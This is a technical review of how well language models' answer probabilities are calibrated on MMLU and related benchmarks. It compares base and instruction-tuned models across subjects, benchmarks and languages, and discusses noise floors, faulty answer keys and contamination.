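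Outside researchers have had more success checking the calibration of post-trained models, because OpenAI's API returned token probabilities for some of them. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave a confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. These answers are calibrated only if practically all of them match the answer key, which is difficult because a known share of MMLU's keys are wrong.

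The closest thing to a replication is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which computed an all-options ECE on MMLU for other companies' open-weight models and also found the base versions better calibrated. The one OpenAI model it tested, GPT-5.2, was post-trained. The lack of access also rules out methods that use a base model to repair its post-trained version, because they need the base model's output probabilities, as *BaseCal* (2026) acknowledges.

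Even post-trained models are becoming harder to check. *CalVerT* (2026), a study of AI agents that need calibrated confidence scores, limited its closed models to older GPT models because newer closed models no longer return the probabilities of their top tokens.

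## Comparing model families: which base models lie near the diagonal

Outsiders can't run the models behind Anthropic's curves or the GPT-4 plot. To learn whether good calibration is common among base models, researchers need to test several families the same way, preferably families whose weights anyone can download.

DeepMind's Gopher was the first large model whose developers reported good calibration on MMLU. Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 58% of the training text came from web pages, 27% from books, 10% from news, 3% from code and 2% from Wikipedia. With five solved examples in the prompt, Gopher answered 60.0% of MMLU questions correctly.

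Gopher's result is evidence about only the largest model in the family. The smaller ones scored between 25.7% and 29.5% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so only the largest could be both accurate and well calibrated.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that models learn from code to connect answer letters with answer texts. Code made up about 10% of the training data for Anthropic's models and only 3% for Gopher, yet Gopher did well on MMLU. A small share of code is evidently enough, although 3% of Gopher's 300 billion training tokens is still 9 billion.

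### Eleven models on the same questions

The Llama 3.1 8B figures discussed earlier come from a wider comparison in *Mind the Gap*. These are its zero-shot MMLU results for the models it treats as base models, reading the token that joins the space and the letter:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 24.4% | 4.05% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.9% | 1.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 0.50% |
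| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 1.16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3% | 0.51% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.7% | 0.74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 1.74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.3% | 0.91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 3.05% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2% | 0.72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.6% | 1.95% |

The ECEs of the instruction-tuned versions were 3.77% for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.87% for Llama 3.1 70B, 11.98% for Mistral 7B and 20.36% for Gemma 3 4B.

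Every base model in the table has a fairly low ECE, at accuracies from 24% to 83%. EleutherAI's 2021 model GPT-Neo does no better than guessing, so its ECE mainly reflects letter probabilities that are more uneven than its accuracy justifies. Llama 2 7B is more interesting because it does somewhat better than guessing and its confidence is low enough to match its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Gopher did, with a thirty-fifth of the parameters and no solved examples in the prompt.

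Some of the eleven models may not be base models. The study lists model names without the exact checkpoints, and developers use names inconsistently. "Qwen 2.5 7B" normally means the base model, since the post-trained version has "Instruct" in its name. But Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, list "Qwen3-8B", with no suffix, among their post-trained models. They measured an average ECE of 16.4% for it across MMLU subjects. The much lower 1.95% in the table suggests that *Mind the Gap* used the base version, although the two studies also used different prompts. Mistral Small 24B could also be either version, because Mistral published both a base and an instruction-tuned model.

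It would be circular to infer from a model's low ECE that it is a base model and then count it as evidence that base models have low ECEs. It is safer to draw the conclusion from the other nine models.

### What the ECE column probably measures

The ECEs of 0.50% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.51% for Mistral 7B look suspiciously low. *Mind the Gap* gives the formula for top-answer ECE, which has a noise floor of about 0.8% here.

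Those two values could be due to chance. With sampling noise, a perfectly calibrated model with about 64% accuracy would have a measured calibration error of about 0.4% to 1.2%, and roughly one time in ten the error would be 0.5% or lower. The other low values are less surprising because this noise floor falls as accuracy rises. Qwen 2.5 72B probably gives most of its answers more than 90% confidence, and the accuracy of such answers varies little by chance, so its floor is nearer 0.6%, slightly below its measured 0.72%.

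The instruction-tuned models' results are a stronger reason to doubt that the column shows top-answer ECE. Gemma 3 4B Instruct answered 57.8% of the questions correctly. If it put nearly all its probability on one letter for every question, as many instruction-tuned models do, its top-answer ECE would be close to its error rate of 42.2%. Its all-options ECE would be half that, or 21.1%, which is close to the published 20.4%.

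This could be a coincidence if the model's average confidence happened to be about 78%, halfway between its accuracy and 100%, but the same coincidence would have to recur on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and OpenbookQA. On those benchmarks, the published ECE is also between 92% and 95% of half the model's error rate, even though the error rates range from 10% to 50%.

Luo and colleagues also report a higher average ECE on MMLU for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, 24.9%, about twice the 12.0% in *Mind the Gap*. They used different prompts and averaged over subjects, so the comparison isn't proof. The column most likely contains all-options ECEs, despite the printed formula, but checking the evaluation code would settle the question.

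If so, the base models' top-answer ECEs are probably about twice the published values, which would be around 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They would be higher still if errors on different options cancelled within bins. The noise floor would also be lower, at about 0.3% for a model with 64% accuracy. The two suspicious values would then lie slightly above the floor instead of below it, as expected for a nearly calibrated model.

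The table is a poor basis for ranking the best models. Putting the answer labels in parentheses raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.50% to 1.07%, enough to move it from first place to fifth. The choice of answer token matters even more for some models. Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 1.74% with the joined token and 7.40% with the bare letter. The latter is the worst of the modern base models.

The larger differences are more likely to be real. Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are well above the noise floor under both readings of the column. Calibration varies within the Qwen family, though, since Qwen 2.5 72B is among the best calibrated models. Size has no consistent effect either. The larger model has the lower ECE in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 pairs, but the higher ECE in the Llama 3.1 pair.

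### Llama with and without solved examples

An earlier study of Llama, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023), reached a less favourable conclusion about zero-shot prompts. It tested the first two generations of Llama base models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and six other datasets. On MMLU, the base models were clearly underconfident with plain letters and no solved examples, but well calibrated with five examples.

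The difference comes largely from how they measured confidence. They used the raw probability of the chosen letter over the whole vocabulary. This is the product of the letter's normalised probability, which reflects what they call answer uncertainty, and the label mass (the total probability on the answer letters), which reflects what they call format uncertainty. Without solved examples, the base models had low label mass, so they looked underconfident. Adding solved examples raised the label mass, and the underconfidence disappeared.

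To check this, He and colleagues also ended the prompt with an opening parenthesis, "Answer: (". A letter is then almost the only sensible continuation, so little uncertainty about the format remains, even without examples. The gap in ECE between zero-shot and five-shot prompts narrowed markedly, as their explanation predicts.

They also assume that a base model's answer uncertainty is well calibrated once its format uncertainty is removed. The later result for Llama 2 7B supports this assumption. *Mind the Gap* removed format uncertainty arithmetically, by normalising the letter probabilities, and obtained an ECE of 1.15% with no solved examples. This model's poor zero-shot calibration therefore reflects the form of its reply more than its judgement of the options.

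The assumption may hold better for some models than others. Llama 2 70B fitted it most consistently across the seven datasets, and the larger base models were least affected by the choice of solved examples in the prompt. He et al. conclude, like Kadavath et al., that larger base models are better calibrated. The mixed pattern in the 2025 table and the open-question tests by Nakkiran et al. don't show this trend. One possible reason for the difference is that larger models are mainly better at handling the format, which would matter more for the older models and for raw probabilities. But no study has separated the effects of size and format across several families.

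### Newer base models and the wrong prompt

In 2026, Müller and colleagues extended OpenAI's comparison of the GPT-4 base model with its post-trained version. They used open-weight models and four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models answered with a single letter after three solved examples, and the reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first.

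The study covers models from five providers, but the evidence on base models is narrower. The OpenAI models were reasoning models with no published base version, and the researchers excluded Google's Gemma 3 27B base model because they couldn't retrieve its letter probabilities. That leaves five base models from three companies:

| Base model | Developer | Total parameters | Instruction-tuned model in the comparison |
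|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Mistral | 8 billion, as listed | Mistral Nemo Instruct |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | 24 billion | Mistral Small 3.2 Instruct |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 70 billion | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 109 billion | Llama 4 Scout Instruct |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 30 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |

Llama 4 Scout and the Qwen3 model are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They are useful additions because every model in the 2025 table uses all of its parameters for each token.

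The base models' confidences were spread over a range of values, so their curves show calibration on uncertain answers as well as certain ones. Instruction tuning usually collapsed confidence onto one letter, but Mistral's models were an exception. The base models' curves were closer to the diagonal on MMLU than on the mathematics and science questions, where ECE was generally much higher.

However, after writing out their reasoning, the Qwen3 reasoning model and two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 were about as well calibrated as the base models or better. So the calibration curve for a model's letter probabilities can still lie near the diagonal after further training.

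The main weakness is the prompt, which suited instruction-tuned models much better than base models. It opens by describing the model as "a highly capable language model trained for multiple-choice question answering". A chat model can treat that as an instruction, but to a base model it is the beginning of an unusual document, which may not help it predict what comes next.

This probably makes the base models look worse than they are, so it doesn't undermine the finding that instruction tuning usually harms calibration. But it makes the base-model curves a poor estimate of how well those models can be calibrated. Müller and colleagues published the plots for all four prompts, with the ECEs below them. The plots for the prompt without instructions are the best starting point for comparing base models, because that prompt suited them best.

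Gemma's exclusion also looks more like a problem with the test than with the model. The smaller Gemma 3 12B base model scored 71.3% in *Mind the Gap*, with an ECE of 0.91%. The excluded model is from the same generation and has more than twice as many parameters, so it should also be able to handle the multiple-choice format.

Luo and colleagues also compare MMLU calibration curves for a base model and its post-trained version from each of four families. Every post-trained model was overconfident. The paper describes base models as well calibrated in general, and its method for correcting post-trained models relies on this. But its own measurements on a medical benchmark include base-model ECEs of 4.4% to 9.5%, so a base model that is well calibrated on MMLU may not be well calibrated on other questions.

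Base models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba all come close to the diagonal on MMLU under a suitable prompt, so the pattern in the GPT-4 plot is probably not peculiar to that model. However, none of the base models tested is newer than July 2025, and developers have been changing how they train such models.

### Are recent base models still pure text predictors?

Developers increasingly change the mix of training text towards the end of pretraining. They reduce the share of ordinary web pages and add material that resembles the tasks they care about, such as worked problems, exam questions with answers, and instructions followed by good replies. OpenAI did something similar when it mixed questions from two mathematics benchmarks into GPT-4's pretraining data.

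A model trained in this way is still a base model in the sense that it learns by predicting the next token and the log loss rewards it for accurate probabilities. But the argument for calibration concerns the text the model trained on, which now includes many exam questions. Whether these questions help or harm calibration depends on what they are like and how often they appear in training.

Training on many lettered questions should improve calibration somewhat. It makes a model more likely to answer with a letter and to connect that letter with the right option. It also gives calibration on exam questions a larger effect on the training loss. If such questions make up one in a thousand predictions, a rule that improves confidence only on them lowers the loss very little. If they make up one in twenty, the same rule lowers it fifty times as much, and the model is more likely to learn it.

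This works best if each question appears only once in training. The model then has to predict the answer before it has learned it, as it will on the test, so overconfidence raises its loss. If the developers repeat the questions many times, the model can memorise the answers. It is then right nearly every time and can lower its loss by assigning each answer a probability close to 100%. Training on those repeated questions doesn't teach it to be less confident about questions it has never seen.

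He and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how this might happen. They trained Llama 1 7B to find a given English word among four lettered options, an artificial task on which the original model got 70% of questions right. They trained one version only on the opening parenthesis of the reply and another only on the correct letter, both with the ordinary log loss.

Training on the parenthesis made the model more likely to answer in the right format but left its accuracy and confidence on MMLU close to those of the original model when given solved examples. Training on the letter raised accuracy on the artificial task to 100% and made the model overconfident on MMLU. The task contained no knowledge that would help with MMLU, so the model apparently learned to be more confident about letters in general, because high confidence was always justified on its training questions.

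The experiment used one small model and very uniform questions, so real pretraining data may not have the same effect. Results for ordinary instruction data are mixed. He et al. compared published models and found that after fine-tuning on example conversations, Mistral 7B stayed well calibrated on MMLU, while Llama 1 7B became more confident. Luo et al. found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only on example replies had an ECE of 14.9% on medical questions, which rose to 25.1% after preference training. The example replies evidently harmed calibration, but they were probably not the only cause of the poor calibration.

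Synthetic data can also make a base model overconfident. Developers often use an existing chat model to write practice questions or answers. Suppose the chat model's answers are right 80% of the time, and a new base model learns to predict them with 95% accuracy. The base model will then assign these answers about 95% confidence, which matches how often it predicts the chat model's answer but is about 15 points higher than how often that answer is correct.

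Including exam material also makes it more likely that the training data contains questions very similar to MMLU's. If a model's ECE is low because it memorized answers, its ECE would not stay low on new questions. To show that a base model is calibrated, a developer should therefore test it on questions written after its training data was collected.

The 2025 table can't show which of these effects is strongest, because the models differ in size, architecture and training text all at once, and most developers don't publish their data mixtures in enough detail to compare them. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B has one of the lowest ECEs, so attributing the higher ECEs of the small Qwen models to exam data would be a mistake.

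Comparing checkpoints of a single model would be much more informative. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from EleutherAI, are well suited to this because their developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. None of the comparisons above includes them, and the DeepSeek models that Müller and colleagues tested were reasoning models, not base models. Researchers could give the same MMLU questions to OLMo just before and just after its training mixture changes. Because the architecture and earlier training would be the same, most of any shift in the calibration curve would come from the new data and the additional training. Researchers could separate those two causes by also training the earlier checkpoint on the old mixture for the same number of tokens.

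## Breaking results down by subject, benchmark and language

Suppose a test covers two subjects with equal numbers of questions, and a model answers every question with 60% confidence. It gets 45% right in one subject and 75% in the other. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the pooled reliability curve is a single point on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. Yet the model is overconfident by 15 points in one subject and underconfident by 15 in the other. Someone who uses it only for the harder subject will trust its answers too much.

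Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated over both together. They describe two stricter conditions. Multi-accuracy requires the model's average confidence to match its accuracy within each group of questions. Multicalibration requires the two to match at every level of confidence within each group, so that, for example, 80% of the mathematics answers with 80% confidence are right. Groups can overlap, since one question can be both a mathematics question and a high-school question.

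Training on log loss puts some pressure on a base model to meet these conditions. In the example, the average loss per question is 0.673 with 60% confidence everywhere, but 0.625 with 45% confidence in the harder subject and 75% in the easier one. A model that can distinguish the subjects can lower its loss by adjusting its confidence for each. But the reduction may be too small for the model to learn this in training, as with any rule that helps only on exam questions.

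### GPT-3's confidence by subject

Hendrycks and colleagues in effect tested multi-accuracy when they introduced MMLU in 2020, by plotting GPT-3's average confidence against its accuracy for each of the 57 subjects. Without solved examples in the prompt, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. GPT-3 tended to be more confident in subjects where it was more accurate, but its confidence in any one subject did not reliably indicate its accuracy there. With solved examples, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81.

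Some of the variation between subjects is noise, because the smallest subjects have 100 questions each. At 40% accuracy, chance gives the measured accuracy on 100 questions a standard deviation of about 5 points. Among 57 subjects of MMLU's sizes, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a gap of about 10 points in one subject. The 24-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 14-point gap is much weaker evidence of miscalibration. The correlation of 0.81 is better evidence that some error remained, because noise alone would probably have left it above 0.9.

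Accuracy sometimes shows whether a model's calibration error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. In Elementary Mathematics, GPT-3's RMS calibration error was 19.4 points without solved examples, and even with examples it got only 29.9% of the questions right. The normalised probability of the top answer is at least 25%, so at this accuracy the model's average confidence can be at most about five points too low, and its error was almost certainly overconfidence. The same reasoning applies to any subject in which a model barely beats chance.

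GPT-3 did better on College Mathematics (35.0%) and College Medicine (47.4%) than on Elementary Mathematics. The subject names could cause miscalibration, because the MMLU prompt includes them. A model trained to predict text may be too confident when the prompt says "elementary", since most people who write about elementary questions find them easy. Nobody has tested this explanation on GPT-3.

These results are compatible with the good calibration curves for later models. GPT-3 was a much weaker model, with a zero-shot accuracy of 37.7%, and its calibration errors were within individual subjects. Pooling subjects can hide such errors, so the later curves don't show that they have gone away.

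### Newer models by subject

Subject-by-subject results for recent base models are scarce. *I-CALM* (2026) gives some for a post-trained model, GPT-4o mini, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Calibration was fairly similar across most subjects but notably worse in law and engineering, both for the token probability of the chosen option and for the model's stated confidence. In law, the ECE was above 0.40 with at least one version of the prompt. Post-training often damages calibration, so these figures don't show how large the error in law would be for a base model, but they do suggest checking law and engineering first.

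Calibration may also differ by subject. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 14 million answers from 1,000 language models. Models' ability in science and mathematics had a correlation of 0.965 with their ability in the other subjects, but different features made the questions hard. A high density of named people, places and things made science questions harder, while in other subjects it helped models recall the answer. A model that judged difficulty by the same features in every subject would be overconfident in some and underconfident in others.

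Anyone who has recorded a base model's letter probabilities can compare its calibration across subjects without running the model again. ECE has a high noise floor on 100 questions, so it is a bad choice for individual subjects. The signed gap between average confidence and accuracy is less noisy and also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Professional Law has 1,534 test questions and Moral Scenarios has 895, so chance moves their gaps by only one or two points. Formal Logic has 126, and its gap could easily be off by 4 or 5 points. It would be better to pool it with other subjects that need step-by-step deduction and compare that group with subjects that mostly test recall, such as geography and history.

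Another reason to check Moral Scenarios separately is that the model has to combine two judgements into one letter. Each question describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong, and the four options are the possible combinations. Anthropic's models had trouble with "none of the above", which also requires several judgements at once.

### The same models on other benchmarks

Results by benchmark are easier to find. *Mind the Gap* tested the same models on MMLU and five other multiple-choice tests, zero-shot and with the same method. OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and the other tests have come up already. These are the ECEs for seven of the base models, in percent, reading the token that joins the space and the letter:

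| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | OpenbookQA | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
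| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| *Number of questions* | 14,042 | 2,365 | 1,172 | 500 | 10,003 | 817 |

These are probably all-options ECEs, so the errors in the top answers would be about twice as large. The tests also differ greatly in size, and smaller tests produce larger ECEs by chance. A perfectly calibrated model with middling accuracy would have an all-options ECE of about 0.3 points on MMLU, 1.2 on TruthfulQA and 1.5 on OpenbookQA. Llama 3.1 8B's 1.0% on OpenbookQA is therefore no worse than its 0.5% on MMLU, but its 7.1% on TruthfulQA is far more than chance would produce and is a real calibration failure.

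A model that is well calibrated on one benchmark can be poorly calibrated on another. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest ECE in the table on MMLU but the second highest on TruthfulQA. Qwen 2.5 7B has the highest on MMLU and the lowest on HellaSwag.

If the common misconceptions behind TruthfulQA's questions mislead a base model, it should be overconfident on that benchmark. Gemma 3 4B fits this prediction. It answered only 33% of the questions correctly, so if its confidence in its top answers is off by about 20 points, it must be overconfident. Underconfidence would put its average confidence at about 13%, but the top answer among seven options must have a probability of at least 14%. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 46% correctly, so its error could in principle be overconfidence or underconfidence.

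But the larger models were well calibrated on the same questions. Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 2.1%, Qwen 2.5 72B 1.9% and Mistral Small 24B 1.5%, all fairly near the noise floor. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that its largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA, and suggests that misconceptions don't always prevent good calibration. Larger models may have learned to recognise trick questions. Their training text contains the misconceptions but also many articles that correct them.

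An evaluator can test whether popular errors are the cause by looking at which wrong options a model chooses. If the model is repeating a misconception, its confident mistakes should fall on the option that states it, and other models should choose the same option. Confident mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options need a different explanation. GPT-3 made the first kind of mistake on MMLU when it chose 23, with 97.5% confidence, as the number of chromosomes in a human somatic cell. The correct answer is 46, but "23" often appears in text about chromosomes because they come in 23 pairs.

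Llama 2 7B's calibration was worst on ARC Easy, where its accuracy was 61.5% and the calibration error in its top answers was about 18 points. Its average confidence would then be either 43% or 80%. The lower figure is far more likely, because on MMLU the model's confidence was close to its accuracy of 39%. So the model was probably underconfident on ARC Easy, with confidence only slightly higher than on MMLU. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Confidence varies less than difficulty does, so people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in the confidence that models state in words. The newer base models in the table mostly don't have this problem on ARC Easy.

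### Questions that need calculation

ECE was higher on the mathematics and science questions of GSM8K-MC and GPQA than on MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall. Müller and colleagues suggest that this is because letter probabilities capture a model's uncertainty about a fact but not the uncertainty that builds up over several dependent steps. ECE has no sign, so the higher values don't show whether the models became overconfident or underconfident, but the paper's calibration plots show this for each model.

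Calculation plausibly causes some of the error. A model that has to answer with one letter can't write out the steps, and it may state a method correctly but fail to carry it out. GPT-3, for example, could complete the list of arithmetic operations in their standard order, yet it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues found that nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical subjects that emphasise calculation.

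A model that can't solve a calculation problem can still be calibrated if it gives 25% to each option. Such problems harm calibration only if the model's probabilities also fail to reflect that it can't solve them. For instance, it might give an option a higher probability because it resembles the numbers in the problem, even though that resemblance is weak evidence that the option is correct.

The comparison between datasets has other weaknesses. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so even a calibrated model would typically have a top-answer ECE of 4 or 5 points on it. The prompt was poorly suited to base models on every dataset. Its three solved examples, which also preceded the graduate-level science questions, included one asking for the capital of France. Base models infer the type of test from such examples, so these could lead them to predict answers as if the questions were easy.

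A better test would sort questions by whether they need calculation and keep everything else the same. One way is to have a second model answer each MMLU question twice, once directly and once after written reasoning. The questions it gets right only after reasoning are mostly those that need several steps. Using a second model avoids selecting questions based on the same answers that are being scored. If calculation is the problem, the tested model's direct answers to these questions should be much worse calibrated than its direct answers to equally hard questions of fact.

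Good calibration on knowledge questions is also weak evidence that a model can use probabilities stated in the text. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, described a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and had models predict the colour drawn. Red should get 50.2%, but GPT-4o, a post-trained model, gave it 99.7%. The base models in the study gave the two colour words only 30% to 54% of the probability on average, with the rest going to other continuations.

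### Other languages

Two studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model on translations of MMLU. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent:

| Language | *Mind the Gap* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63.9, 0.5 | 60.3, 2.0 |
| Spanish | 56.5, 1.1 | 52.5, 2.3 |
| French | 56.3, 1.1 | 52.5, 2.2 |
| German | 55.2, 1.2 | 51.5, 2.2 |
| Chinese | 51.9, 2.1 | |
| Hindi | 45.5, 2.1 | 43.3, 1.9 |
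| Korean | | 44.7, 3.3 |
| Bengali | | 37.5, 2.7 |
| Amharic | | 29.2, 5.5 |

The model stayed close to calibrated in most of these languages, even where its accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than in English. In Hindi, its confidence was lower to match its lower accuracy. Its results in Chinese are also respectable, given that Meta doesn't list Chinese among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports.

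The two columns come from different methods. Huang and colleagues used GlobalMMLU, which has the same 14,000 questions in 42 languages, and computed confidence from the options' normalised perplexities (perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token). Their formula is for top-answer ECE. If the figures from *Mind the Gap* are all-options ECEs, doubling them gives about 2.2% for Spanish and French, almost exactly what Huang and colleagues found. The results then differ only for English, slightly, and for Hindi, where one study has about 4% and the other 1.9%.

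The choice of answer token mattered even more outside English. When *Mind the Gap* read the bare letter instead of the joined token, the ECE rose from 2.1% to 7.2% in Chinese and from 2.1% to 6.4% in Hindi. Comparing languages using the bare letter would therefore make the model look badly calibrated in Chinese, even though most of the error comes from the measurement.

Huang and colleagues also tested two weaker base models:

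| Base model | English | Average of all languages | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.1, 3.2 | 32.6, 5.1 | 26.8, 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.6, 2.2 | 35.4, 4.1 | 25.6, 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3, 2.0 | 43.1, 2.3 | 29.2, 5.5 |

Of the languages shown here, all three models were worst calibrated in Amharic. They got 26% to 29% of the Amharic questions right, and confidence can't fall below 25%, so the error must be mainly overconfidence.

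This overconfidence is mild, though. Mistral 7B's answers in Amharic had an average entropy of 1.96 bits, where 2 bits would mean 25% for every option. Probabilities of 33%, 27%, 21% and 19% have about that entropy. The model had almost no preference, but the evaluator still takes the highest probability as its confidence. If the small differences between options are unrelated to which answer is correct, the top answer in this example has 33% confidence and 25% accuracy, for an ECE of 8 points. The same can happen in English in any subject the model knows nothing about.

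Translation errors could add to the problem. If a mistranslated question or option makes the answer key wrong, it affects the calibration curve in the same way as a wrong key in the original. Comparing a model's results on professionally checked and machine-translated questions in the same language would show how much of the error comes from translation.

*AraSTEM* (2025) used Arabic questions on science and mathematics. Of the four best-performing models, Jais, Bloomz and AceGPT were overconfident on the answers they were most sure of, while Llama 3.1's confidence on such answers matched its accuracy. At least some of these models were not base models, so the result is better evidence of the test's difficulty than of the effects of pretraining.

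Huang and colleagues also report results on a second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, but their base-model figures are inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B has an accuracy of 19.2%, an average entropy of 0.39 bits and an ECE of 14.3%. That entropy implies that the top answer had at least 76% of the probability on average. Average confidence was therefore at least 57 points above accuracy, so the top-answer ECE must be at least 57%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures shouldn't count as evidence for or against calibration on harder multilingual questions.

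### Wrong answer keys

Gema and colleagues, who estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, tried to find the original source of each question to confirm the error. Suppose for simplicity that the key is simply wrong on 6% of questions, spread evenly over the test, and that a model's probabilities are calibrated against the true answers:

| Confidence | Accuracy against the key | Gap |
|---|---|---|
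| 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 40% | 39% | 1 point |

Errors in the answer key distort the calibration curve most at high confidence. A model that is nearly always right, and gives its answers correspondingly high confidence, can't score above 94% because some of its correct answers are marked wrong. Common misconceptions and failed calculations can cause overconfidence anywhere on the curve, so a curve that shows good calibration up to about 80% confidence and then flattens suggests errors in the answer key.

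Yet the best base models don't show an error this large. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 83.2% on MMLU with an ECE of 0.72%. If the model gave 99% probability to its top answer on 70% of the questions, wrong answer keys spread evenly across the benchmark would cause a top-answer ECE of at least 4 points and an all-options ECE of about 2. So the faults must add less calibration error than the simple calculation implies.

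There are several likely reasons. The 6.49% includes unclear questions and questions with two correct options, where the model may still prefer the keyed answer. The faults are also concentrated in a few subjects, such as virology. Models are probably less confident on badly written questions too, so fewer of the faulty questions fall in the top bin.

Base models may also have learned to allow for errors in answer keys. If about 6% of the keyed answers on the web are wrong, a model minimizes log loss by assigning about 94% probability to the correct answer, even when that answer is not in doubt. Such a model would be calibrated against MMLU's key but underconfident about the facts. Removing the faulty questions would move its calibration curve from the diagonal to slightly above it.

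One can measure the effect of the faulty questions by removing them from MMLU-Redux, the set that Gema and colleagues rechecked. The comparison has to stay within MMLU-Redux, because it takes 100 questions from every subject and so weights the subjects differently from MMLU. Removing the faulty questions is safer than trying to correct them, since Gema and colleagues did not replace the wrong keys with their experts' suggested answers.

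### Test questions seen in training

Contamination can improve a calibration curve, worsen it or leave it unchanged. A model that has memorised a question and its answer will be nearly certain and nearly always match the key, so it is calibrated on that question. Suppose it has memorised 14% of a test, and on the rest it gives 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, while its ECE falls from 10 points to 8.6. A leak of this size raises accuracy by more points than it lowers ECE, and it couldn't bring a badly calibrated model's ECE down to 1%.

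Partial memorization is a greater risk to calibration than full memorization. If a question appeared often in the training data but the model learned its answer poorly, familiarity may raise the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. The model would then be overconfident on old, widely copied questions but not on new ones. Direct tests of this in base models seem to be lacking.

The 14% in the example is close to the 13.8% of sampled MMLU questions that *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found on the web. It searched for 513 questions, nine from each subject, and flagged a question if the search results contained the text of the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The rate was 18.1% in science and mathematics and 10.3% in the humanities.

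These rates measure how many questions are easy to find online, not how many a model trained on. They may also be too high in some subjects. Elementary Mathematics had one of the highest rates, at three questions out of nine, but its answers are often short numbers, which can turn up in search results by accident. The paper estimates that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in science and mathematics, but it gets this figure by multiplying the rate by the accuracy and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the effect in any model.

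Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 for signs of memorisation. If the model had memorised the questions in some subjects, it should have given their text unusually high probability and answered them more accurately. Across subjects, the correlation between probability and accuracy was instead negative, at −0.43 without solved examples and −0.56 with them. They also note that most of the questions came from documents that print the answers on a separate page. This is decent evidence against wholesale memorisation, but subject averages would not reveal a few dozen memorised questions.

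For newer models, the most useful test for contamination compares a model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the wording should be more confident on the original. *PaCoST* (2024) introduced the test and defined contamination as training that raised the probability of the benchmark's answer given its question. *MMBench-Live* (2026) applied the test to a post-trained model that reads both images and text, and found a smaller difference in confidence on its newly collected questions than on the older benchmark MMBench.

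The method needs a control, because a clumsy paraphrase can lower confidence even on questions that were not in the training data. An evaluator should therefore apply the same paraphrasing to questions written after the model's training data ended, and count only the extra drop in confidence on the older questions. The evaluator should also check accuracy on the paraphrases. If accuracy falls along with confidence, the model had memorised the answers, and its original calibration curve was still accurate for those questions. If confidence falls but accuracy stays the same, the familiar wording was raising the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

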